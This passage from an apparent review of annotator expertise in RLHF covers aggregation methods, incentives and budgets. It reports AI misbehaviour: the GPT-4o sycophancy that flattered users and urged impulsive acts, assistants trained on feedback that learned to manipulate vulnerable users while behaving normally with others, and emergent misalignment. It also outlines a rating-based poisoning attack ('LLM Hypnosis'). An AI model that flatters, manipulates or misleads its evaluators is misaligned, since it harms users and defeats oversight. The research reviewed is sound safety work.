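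In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. One commenter on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and that later papers had cited it that way.

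If the reply is right about the purpose, the experiment is a good model of an annotator who knows nothing about the subject and can only judge how an answer sounds, which is close to the position of a lay annotator reading about the sachet. The experiment represents RLHF in general poorly, because annotators usually know something and the assistant can often find the right answer. The models were small and date from 2023, so the figures aren't estimates for current assistants.

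### Users as annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has rewarded misleading answers in commercial systems, but they attribute this to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from paid annotators' labels.

Unlike a paid annotator, who follows instructions and has no stake in the answer, a user who clicks a thumbs-up button asked the question themselves, often because they don't know the answer, and may be hoping for a particular reply. For example, a user with a cold may want to take a sachet of cold remedy that could harm their liver. If the assistant says they can, they may well click thumbs-up within a minute, long before any harm becomes apparent.

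In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly because of such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful.

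OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of bad advice could affect many people.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included newer data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. The ratings are therefore one probable cause among several, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. In its first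 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said more generally that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a test of whether users are pleased, so this test wasn't an independent check on the reward. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch.

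Other evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is common. A 2026 study in *Science*, summarised by Stanford (2026), found that chatbots were far more agreeable than people when giving advice about personal relationships, and affirmed users even when the users' behaviour was harmful or illegal. This advice made users more convinced they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable models. Paid annotators show some of the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons in Anthropic's preference data.

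Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A milder response is to keep thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says usually mean something went wrong. But a user may also click thumbs-down because the assistant told them not to take the sachet.

### Users who can be steered, and users who steer

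An assistant trained on ratings can get a higher reward by manipulating the person who gives them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small assistants on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users were easy to manipulate and would, for example, approve of a therapy chatbot that encouraged a destructive habit. Even when such users made up only 2 per cent of the population, the assistants learned to identify them and behave badly with them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

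A developer who tests such an assistant on typical users might therefore see nothing wrong. Average ratings would also hide the problem, because the harmful conversations are few and receive high scores. The users in the experiment were language models with deliberately simple weaknesses, so it shows that this targeting can emerge, but not how often it would happen with people.

Users can also deliberately train a model to give wrong answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access to the chat window and rating buttons. The attacker asks the model to produce at random either a harmless answer or a false one, then approves the false one whenever it appears. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to users who never saw the attacker's request. The researchers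 used this method to insert invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

An attack through false ratings works only if the developer trains on the attacker's conversations, so filtering out suspicious prompts could help. But an attacker's false rating looks the same as an honest mistake by a user who believes the false answer, and training on either has the same effect.

### Bad advice as demonstrations

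Harmful answers can also enter training as demonstrations. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the bad examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it behaved this way about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

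In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced a similar effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice written in plain language. Some of these models gave broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time.

All the demonstrations in these main experiments were bad, which is unlikely in a real dataset. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect advice in different proportions. Wider misbehaviour appeared once 25 to 75 per cent of the advice was incorrect, depending on the subject. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), by Hu and colleagues, reports that honest behaviour fell by more than 20 per cent when only 1 per cent of the examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset were bad. The studies used different models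 and measured different behaviour, so a developer can't treat any one proportion as safe.

These demonstrations were also wrong on purpose, whereas a non-expert who writes the friendly paracetamol answer is trying to help. Intent can matter if it shows in the text. In one of Betley and colleagues' comparisons, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model what sort of assistant would give such answers, and secretly giving someone unsafe code suggests a malicious assistant in a way that providing a teaching example doesn't. The OpenAI study supports this explanation, since an internal feature linked to morally dubious characters became more active in the misbehaving models.

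Training data doesn't show which wrong answers were honest mistakes, however. If the model has already learned that cold remedies can contain paracetamol, a confident statement that the sachet is safe may look like it came from someone who doesn't care about the user. Otherwise, it looks like any other medical advice. Non-experts' mistakes may therefore change a model's general behaviour most on subjects where the model has learned more than the annotator knows. This is conjecture, because the experiments didn't use people's good-faith errors.

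Non-experts usually get many things right, so their mistakes are unlikely to make up a quarter of a broad collection of demonstrations. Mistakes could easily exceed that share in a small, specialised collection, especially if everyone writing it shares the same misconception. The OpenAI researchers also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred correct examples largely reversed the wider misbehaviour, but the developer must first notice the problem and find someone who can tell which examples are correct.

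### Expert labels for harmful advice

People act on what assistants tell them, which makes missed errors more harmful. The UK AI Security Institute ran a trial with 2,302 people, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75.6 per cent of this group said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had.

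To protect the participants, the researchers needed a program that could recognise harmful advice while GPT-4o was writing it. Through the data company Pareto AI, they recruited clinicians, occupational coaches, and family and relationship counsellors, all licensed, to define harm instead of relying on general annotators. These experts wrote rubrics and graded safe and harmful answers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). According to Pareto, the dataset contains 6,707 graded examples.

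Luettgau and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the grades. It predicted the exact grade 70 per cent of the time. A second version, which only had to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 3 and 4, was right 96 per cent of the time. On this easier task, the same Llama model without the experts' examples scored 77 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 93 per cent.

Training on the experts' labels made a small, cheap model a slightly better detector than a much larger one. The 96 per cent figure excludes grade 2, which presumably includes many of the borderline cases where expert judgement matters most. The experts' grades also served as the correct answers in the test. The result is good evidence that a model can learn professionals' standards, but it doesn't show how much the professional licences contributed, because no second model was trained on lay people's grades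 for comparison.

During the trial, the detector checked every answer from GPT-4o and replaced any that it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that 0.09 per cent of all answers were potentially harmful. Without the detector, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these answers. The true number could be higher, since the review didn't include harmful answers that the detector had missed.

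Telling GPT-4o to follow safe professional practice made no detectable difference to the rate of harmful advice, but the trial had so few harmful answers that it could have detected only a large effect. Pareto nonetheless presents the result as evidence that such instructions don't work.

### Whose idea of harm?

When the question is whether a remark is offensive, an annotator's background may matter more than a professional licence.

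For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The model had no safety training, so many of its answers were potentially offensive. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in about 85 per cent of cases.

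Some of these differences were linked to people's backgrounds. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but political views and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Conservatives rated the answers about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating, and the differences in rating points may be small.

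The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on equal amounts of data from each group. The table compares the resulting models' answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini and averaged over the seven models.

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
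| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

In each comparison, the group that had judged the original answers more leniently produced the model with the worse score. This is consistent with the effect of missed errors, since training corrects a model less when annotators accept more of its answers. But the scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Its ratings matched human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time, so a bias of this size is possible.

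These results don't show that women or liberals are better annotators. There is no correct label to check toxicity ratings against, and people within each group disagreed a great deal. A developer could reasonably give women's ratings more weight for answers that insult women, on the grounds that they know more about the effect of such remarks. Their experience would then count as a kind of expertise, but that wouldn't justify giving their ratings more weight on every other subject.

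The choice of group also mattered less than how the researchers handled disagreement between raters. In a separate test, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. The 0.084 gap is more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Some of it may reflect the amount of data, because each answer had about three ratings on average and a majority vote reduces them to one.

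## Can more annotators or better statistics make up for low expertise?

A developer that can't afford pharmacists can ask several lay people the same question and take the majority's answer. This works well when people make unrelated mistakes. Suppose annotators have to mark an answer as safe or unsafe, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

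0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

By the same reasoning, nine annotators reach 90.1 per cent and fifteen reach 95.0 per cent.

Now suppose the annotators share a misconception. Each is right 80 per cent of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 30 per cent on the remaining fifth, which involve medicines with hidden ingredients. Their average accuracy is still 70 per cent.

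| Annotators per question | Unrelated mistakes (% right) | Shared misconception (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| 15 | 95.0 | 80.7 |
| Very many | 100 | 80.0 |

Adding annotators improves accuracy on the ordinary questions but lowers it on those about hidden ingredients. A majority vote among nine people is right on 98 per cent of the ordinary questions but on only 10 per cent of the hidden-ingredient ones. With a very large crowd, these figures become 100 and 0 per cent.

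The developer can't detect a shared misconception by measuring how often annotators agree. Two annotators with the misconception give the same label 66 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for two whose mistakes are unrelated, so the group whose majority vote is less accurate looks more consistent. A shared misconception also makes clear majorities less reliable. When at least seven of nine annotators agree, they are wrong about 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated and about 14 per cent if they share the misconception.

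Gold labels do reveal the problem. If a pharmacist checks 100 randomly chosen questions, she should find about 10 wrong majority answers in the first case and 20 in the second. The sample has to include questions on which the crowd mostly agreed, because nearly half of the second crowd's wrong answers won by at least seven votes to two.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. The standard alternative comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aimed to estimate how often different observers made errors in patients' records when the true entries were unknown.

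The method describes each annotator by a table called a confusion matrix. It contains the probability that the annotator gives each label, for each possible true answer. If the developer knew these tables, it could work out the probability of each true answer k:

P(k | labels) ∝ π_k × P(first annotator's label | k) × P(second annotator's label | k) × …

where π_k is how common the answer k is overall. For example, suppose safe and unsafe answers are equally common. A pharmacist who is right 90 per cent of the time says an answer is unsafe, and four lay annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time say it's safe. The pharmacist's label favours "unsafe" by 9 to 1, and each lay label favours "safe" by 1.5 to 1, or about 5 to 1 for all four. The answer is therefore unsafe with a probability of 64 per cent, although four people out of five said the opposite.

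The developer doesn't know the tables, so the method alternates between two steps. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and counts how often each annotator matches it. It then uses those rates in the formula to revise the answers, recounts the matches, and repeats until the rates barely change.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. A majority vote of five reached 87.3 per cent accuracy, and Dawid and Skene's method reached 94.4 per cent. When two mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the method's advantage fell from 7.1 points to between 3.0 and 3.5. Much of its benefit therefore came from recognising annotators whose labels were worse than guesses.

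The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the approach "a popularity contest for labels" because it rates annotators by their agreement with their peers.

Suppose a pharmacist who is right 95 per cent of the time on every kind of question joins the crowd that shares the misconception. The method will tend to treat the crowd's usual answer as the truth. She matches that answer on 95 per cent of the ordinary questions but only 5 per cent of those about hidden ingredients, or 77 per cent overall. A lay annotator matches it on 80 per cent of the ordinary questions and 70 per cent of those about hidden ingredients, or 78 per cent overall. The method would therefore rate the pharmacist as slightly less reliable than the lay annotators.

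*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the method with majority voting in two cases. When most annotators label at random, the method does better, because random labels don't agree with one another and the few good annotators stand out. When there are two types of question and some annotators are experts in only one, the method does worse, because it gives those annotators most of the weight on both types.

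More detailed versions of the method need more data. The simplest version has one number per annotator, while a full table for five possible grades has 20 separate numbers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that using the full table often leads to overfitting on small datasets.

Another extension, GLAD, also estimates how easy each question is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability of a correct label as 1/(1 + e^−αβ), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the question's easiness. As β falls to zero, everyone's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If most people get a question wrong, β has to be negative, and the most able annotators are then the most likely to be wrong. GLAD therefore can't represent a question that only experts get right.

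### Learning whom to trust during training

These methods need several people to label each question, and they combine those labels into one before training starts. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates annotators' reliability while fine-tuning the language model, which works even when only one person labels each question.

Their method treats each label as a mixture. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and the model currently gives answer y a probability of P(y). With probability β, the annotator knows what they're doing, and their label follows the model's probabilities. Otherwise they guess, and each answer has a probability of 1/K. The overall probability of seeing the label y is therefore

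β · P(y) + (1 − β)/K

As in ordinary fine-tuning, training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, so the loss for each label is

loss = −log[β · P(y) + (1 − β)/K]

Each annotator has their own β, which training adjusts along with the model. If β is 1, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. If β is 0, P(y) disappears from the formula, so the label has no effect on the model.

Between these extremes, the label pushes the model's scores in the same direction as cross-entropy does, but with the push multiplied by

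w = β · P(y) ÷ [β · P(y) + (1 − β)/K]

This is the probability that the label came from knowledge instead of a guess. Suppose an annotator answers a four-option question by choosing an option to which the model gives a probability of only 0.05.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trusted annotator (β = 0.9) | Untrusted annotator (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.66 | 1.47 |
| Multiplier w | 1 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
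| Push on the chosen option's score | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The surprising label counts about 30 times as much from the trusted annotator as from the untrusted one. If the model had given the option a probability of 0.8, w would be 0.97 for the trusted annotator and 0.26 for the untrusted one, a ratio of less than four. The method gives the least weight to an untrusted annotator's label when it contradicts the model.

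The same loss also determines how much each annotator is trusted. Training raises an annotator's β when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K, and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the probability is 0.05, which is below 1/4, so even the trusted annotator's β falls slightly. The β of an expert who often corrects the model could fall a lot, unless the model learns from the corrections first.

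Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four collections of real labels. In three, crowdworkers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, whether they were toxic, and whether sentences from film reviews were positive. In the fourth, trained raters had labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The table shows a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy on gold labels, in per cent.

| Collection | One label per item: ordinary | One label per item: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
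|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM was the best method on the first three collections. Averaged over those collections and two model sizes, it beat the best alternative by 4.2 points with one label per item and by 1.6 points with all the labels. It made no real difference on the fourth collection, where the raters were all about equally good, so there were no weaker raters to discount.

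These gains are probably larger than a developer would see with an ordinary crowd, because for each collection the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most or least with the gold labels. For personal attacks, they kept the top and bottom 150 of more than 4,000.

In a second set of tests, the researchers simulated noisy labels by having three artificial annotators each label a third of the questions in five multiple-choice datasets. When one annotator was right 90 per cent of the time and the other two were right 10 per cent of the time, the largest model averaged 64.4 per cent accuracy with REALM and 47.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. When two of the three annotators were good, the difference was only 3.3 points.

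The two poor annotators, described in the paper as "near-random", were worse than random. On PIQA, a dataset with two options per question, random guessing would be right half the time, whereas someone who is right 10 per cent of the time usually chooses the wrong option. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning also learned to choose mostly wrong options, scoring 26.3 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for REALM. Without PIQA, REALM's average advantage falls from 17.3 points to 9.0.

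The same choice helps explain why Dawid and Skene's method failed in a version of the test where all three annotators labelled every question. On one dataset with four options, it scored 19.4 per cent, below both ordinary fine-tuning (44.9) and REALM (56.6). The two poor annotators agree with each other 28 per cent of the time, but each agrees with the good annotator only 12 per cent of the time, so a method that relies on agreement will favour the poor annotators' labels.

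REALM can avoid this because its model also uses the text of the questions. Correct answers follow patterns in the text that a model can learn, while random errors don't. But a shared misconception also follows a pattern. If most annotators think that products with different names are safe to combine, the model can learn that rule from their labels, and REALM would then count the pharmacist's objections as guesses. The simulations didn't test shared misconceptions. In one variation, the poor annotators tended to choose the same wrong option, but their choice depended on the order of the options, not the subject.

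REALM estimates annotator reliability badly when there are only two possible labels. On PIQA, it gave the good annotator a β of just 0.28. This matters for assistants because preference labels without ties have two options, though REALM did improve accuracy on the two real collections of that kind. Its loss also needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't be applied unchanged to demonstrations that people write in their own words.

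Ghiasvand and colleagues took the mixture from earlier work by Beliaev and others on imitation learning. That work treats each recorded action as either what the best policy would do or a random choice. The learner can then estimate each demonstrator's expertise from their recordings, without anyone grading them. In Breakout, this should give less weight to a player who presses buttons at random. It would help less with the tester who never dug a tunnel through the wall, because a player with a consistent style doesn't look random.

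### When expertise depends on the subject

A single number can't describe someone who is reliable on medicines and unreliable on tenancy law. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add this to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = logistic[β · (r_A − r_B)]

Here β is how reliably a particular teacher judges a particular pair. If the packet-checking answer is better by 1.1, a pharmacist with a β of 2 prefers it 90 per cent of the time, while a tenancy lawyer with a β of 0.1 does so 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

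Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained learners on two simple control problems. Sending each pair of behaviors to a random teacher for comparison gave an average reward of 396 for balancing a pole on a cart and 259 for making a two-legged figure walk. Sending each pair to the teacher most reliable for it raised these to 756 and 890. The pole results varied widely across the five runs, so the improvement in walking is the stronger evidence.

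The program that chose the teachers knew their true β values, so the experiment measures what a developer could gain by matching questions to specialists. It doesn't show how to find out who specialises in what, but the researchers suggest looking at how consistently a teacher answers similar questions.

They also found that neither teacher can reliably compare two clips when one falls within the first teacher's area and the other within the second's. Choosing pairs of similar clips helped in the walking task but hurt in the pole task, possibly because the learner learns less from similar clips. Choosing pairs based on both similarity and the learner's uncertainty worked well in both tasks, with rewards of 794 and 939.

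Developers of assistants partly avoid this problem by comparing two answers to the same question, but it can still arise when a question covers more than one subject. A tenant who gets headaches near a faulty boiler needs both medical and legal advice, and a doctor and a lawyer comparing two answers might each prefer the one that is better on their own subject.

When the developer knows each question's subject, REALM can simply use a separate β for each annotator in each subject. In a simulation with three annotators, each good at only one of three subjects, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9 to 61.4 per cent. Training on correct labels gave 64.8 per cent.

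### Crowds that want different things

Annotators may also disagree because they have different goals, just as the contractors' goal in Breakout differed from maximizing the game's score. Giving some annotators less weight is then harder to justify, since nobody has made a mistake.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a method that estimates reliability from how annotators' choices vary together. If their errors are independent and each option is right equally often, the covariance between two people's choices, coded as 1 and −1, is

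(2 × first person's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second person's accuracy − 1)

The covariance between two people's answers is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if they are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.08 if they are right 90 and 55 per cent of the time. Good annotators' answers therefore covary strongly, and a standard calculation, taking the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, gives each person a voting weight.

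Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with most individual error rates between 15 and 40 per cent. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority in about 90 per cent of crowds, usually by less than 4 points. The gain was larger when people differed more in reliability. In a crowd where the gain was about 4 points, learners trained on the weighted votes earned more reward in all three simulated tasks.

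The weights can reveal a group with a different goal. In one test, 11 simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups agreed about which clips were better, and the weights no longer separated them.

A developer could use this method to look for experts who disagree with the crowd, because a few pharmacists among many lay annotators might show up as a small dissenting group. The weights alone don't show whether a minority has better knowledge, a different goal or a misconception. The method also reverses the vote of anyone with a negative weight, so the developer needs to look at the group before using the weights. Chhan and colleagues assume that the majority has the right goal, that errors are independent and that everyone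 labels every pair, and they tested the method only on simulated users.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models together. The paper calls them "experts", but they are parts of a neural network, not people. For each clip, another part of the network sets how much weight each model gets, so one model might come to reward steady movement and another speed.

The experiments used real labels from 100 crowdworkers for simulated running and maze tasks. On six running tasks, robots trained with the four combined reward models scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for those trained with a single model of the same design. When the same number of labelled pairs came from only ten of the crowdworkers, the difference almost disappeared. This supports the idea that the extra reward models help with disagreement between people. The maze result is less clear because the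 paper's text and table differ on which method did better in one of the two tasks.

PrefMoE selects between its reward models based on the clip, without information about who supplied each label. It can therefore represent several standards of judgement, but it can't identify whether one annotator's labels are more accurate than another's.

### Paying people to take care

A developer can pay annotators to be careful instead of correcting careless labels afterwards, but it first needs a way to measure how careful they are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks an answer at random.

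The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert relabel some of their pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal expert would need to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell careful people from careless ones with reasonable confidence. Many of the pairs are close calls, on which careful people also disagree. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a developer that could afford that many expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

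The proposed alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. The expected rate of agreement is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, someone who is careful 95 per cent of the time should repeat their choice on about 93 per cent of the pairs, and someone who is careful 80 per cent of the time on 86 per cent. This check needs no expert, and it works on close calls as long as people's own preferences are stable.

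The developer can then link pay to the result, either by paying a bonus to anyone above a threshold or by raising pay steadily with the rate of agreement. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract in which the developer can observe care directly. With n checked pairs, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44 per cent of its earlier size with the bonus, and to 25 per cent with rising pay. These results are theoretical and describe how fast the loss shrinks, but not its size in money.

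Paying annotators for consistency can reward them for ignoring quality, since an annotator who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself perfectly and can work very quickly. Mixing in some items with gold labels would help catch this.

Neither kind of contract gives people knowledge they don't have. The paper mentions lack of expertise as one cause of poor labels, but in its model every poor label is a coin toss. An annotator who was consistently wrong would earn the full bonus, and would also pass Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency checks. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, but the evaluators still approved many wrong answers.

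### Spending a fixed budget

In the example at the start of this section, it took fifteen annotators who made unrelated mistakes to reach 95 per cent accuracy. If an expert also reaches 95 per cent and charges ten times as much per label, the expert is cheaper. If the annotators share a misconception, adding more of them will not make them as accurate as the expert.

A model can learn from imperfect labels, though, so a developer doesn't need to get every label right. With a budget for 9,000 cheap labels, the developer could have nine people label each of 1,000 questions or have 9,000 questions labelled once each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling more examples once is better, provided that examples are cheap and annotators' quality is above a threshold. Labelling more examples wouldn't correct a misconception that the annotators share.

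*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap and expert labels. Mallen and Belrose priced correct labels at $1 and cheap ones at $0.10. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the cheap labels, then on the correct ones, and looked for the mix that gave the highest accuracy on questions with two possible answers.

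| Budget | Best accuracy (%) | Cheap labels in the best mix (% of labels) |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100 |
| $65 | 70 | 100 |
| $257 | 77 | 90 |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30 |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0 |

With a very small budget, the developer should buy only cheap labels, because a handful of correct ones isn't enough to train on. As the budget grows, the best mix shifts towards correct labels. At $257, nine labels in ten are cheap, but about half the money goes on correct ones. By $1,025, correct labels take about 96 per cent of the money, and with a large enough budget the developer should buy only correct labels.

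At the middle budget, choosing which questions to send to the expert also helped a little. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain, accuracy rose from 77 to 79 per cent. However, the experts can't start until the first stage of training has finished. This method might also miss a shared misconception, since a model that has learned one from the cheap labels may be quite certain of its wrong answers.

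More capable models seem to need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent on a broad test of knowledge after fine-tuning on ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels were worth buying. They consider this weak evidence, because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the test easy. But if the pattern holds, it may be better to buy a few expert labels for a modern assistant, at least when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

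The price ratio of ten is plausible for people, since Mercor's pay figures imply that licensed professionals cost 3 to 17 times as much as simple annotators. But the cheap labels in the experiment came from a small language model trained on 8,000 correct labels, and the budgets don't count the cost of those labels separately. The model's mistakes may also differ from those of lay annotators, who could be more accurate on everyday questions and much less accurate on questions about medicines.

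A developer therefore can't read the right mix for its own task from this table. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) addresses this problem for image labelling, where the best mix also varies between datasets and can't be known in advance. Its method spends the budget in instalments. After each one, it trains several models on different mixes of the labels bought so far, estimates which kind of label would improve the results most for the money, and buys more of that kind. The results came close to those of the best fixed mix. To use this approach for medical answers, a developer would need a test set labelled by pharmacists, because one labelled by lay people would make the cheaper lay labels look better than they are.

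## Can a model become better than the non-experts who supervise it?

An assistant trained only on people's answers and labels can sometimes do better than those people, even without the rewards that let DQfD overtake its human player in Atlantis. The people's mistakes may cancel out, the model may have already learned the right answer in pre-training, or another model may help the annotators judge.

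### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict each move from the text of the earlier moves, without being given the board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

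How well such a model plays depends on its sampling temperature, τ, which sets how strongly it favours its most probable option. If the model gives option k a probability of p_k, it picks that option with probability

p_k^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/τ) over all options j)

Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the good move, and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that matches this data gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, as often as the players do. At 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players, in which the most popular move wins.

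Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. For that first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 points on average, but by more than 5 in a few positions, probably those where a weak player is most likely to blunder.

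The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a stronger player in the same way. The moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, which is consistent with this explanation. The explanation is still tentative, because the researchers compared only three datasets and could measure variety only in positions that occur often.

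The mistakes need to vary because a low temperature makes the most common response even more likely. If the six weaker players had all made the same mistake, it would have a probability of 0.6, and at a low temperature the model would make it almost every time. Similarly, if three annotators in four write the friendly wrong answer about paracetamol, a low temperature can raise the probability of that answer from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

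With written answers, unlike chess moves, a model at a low temperature may not reach the most common conclusion, because it picks the most probable text one piece at a time. Suppose six annotators in ten write a correct answer, two starting with "Check", two with "No" and two with "Don't". The other four write the wrong answer, all starting with "Yes". The most probable first word is then "Yes", so the model begins the minority's answer.

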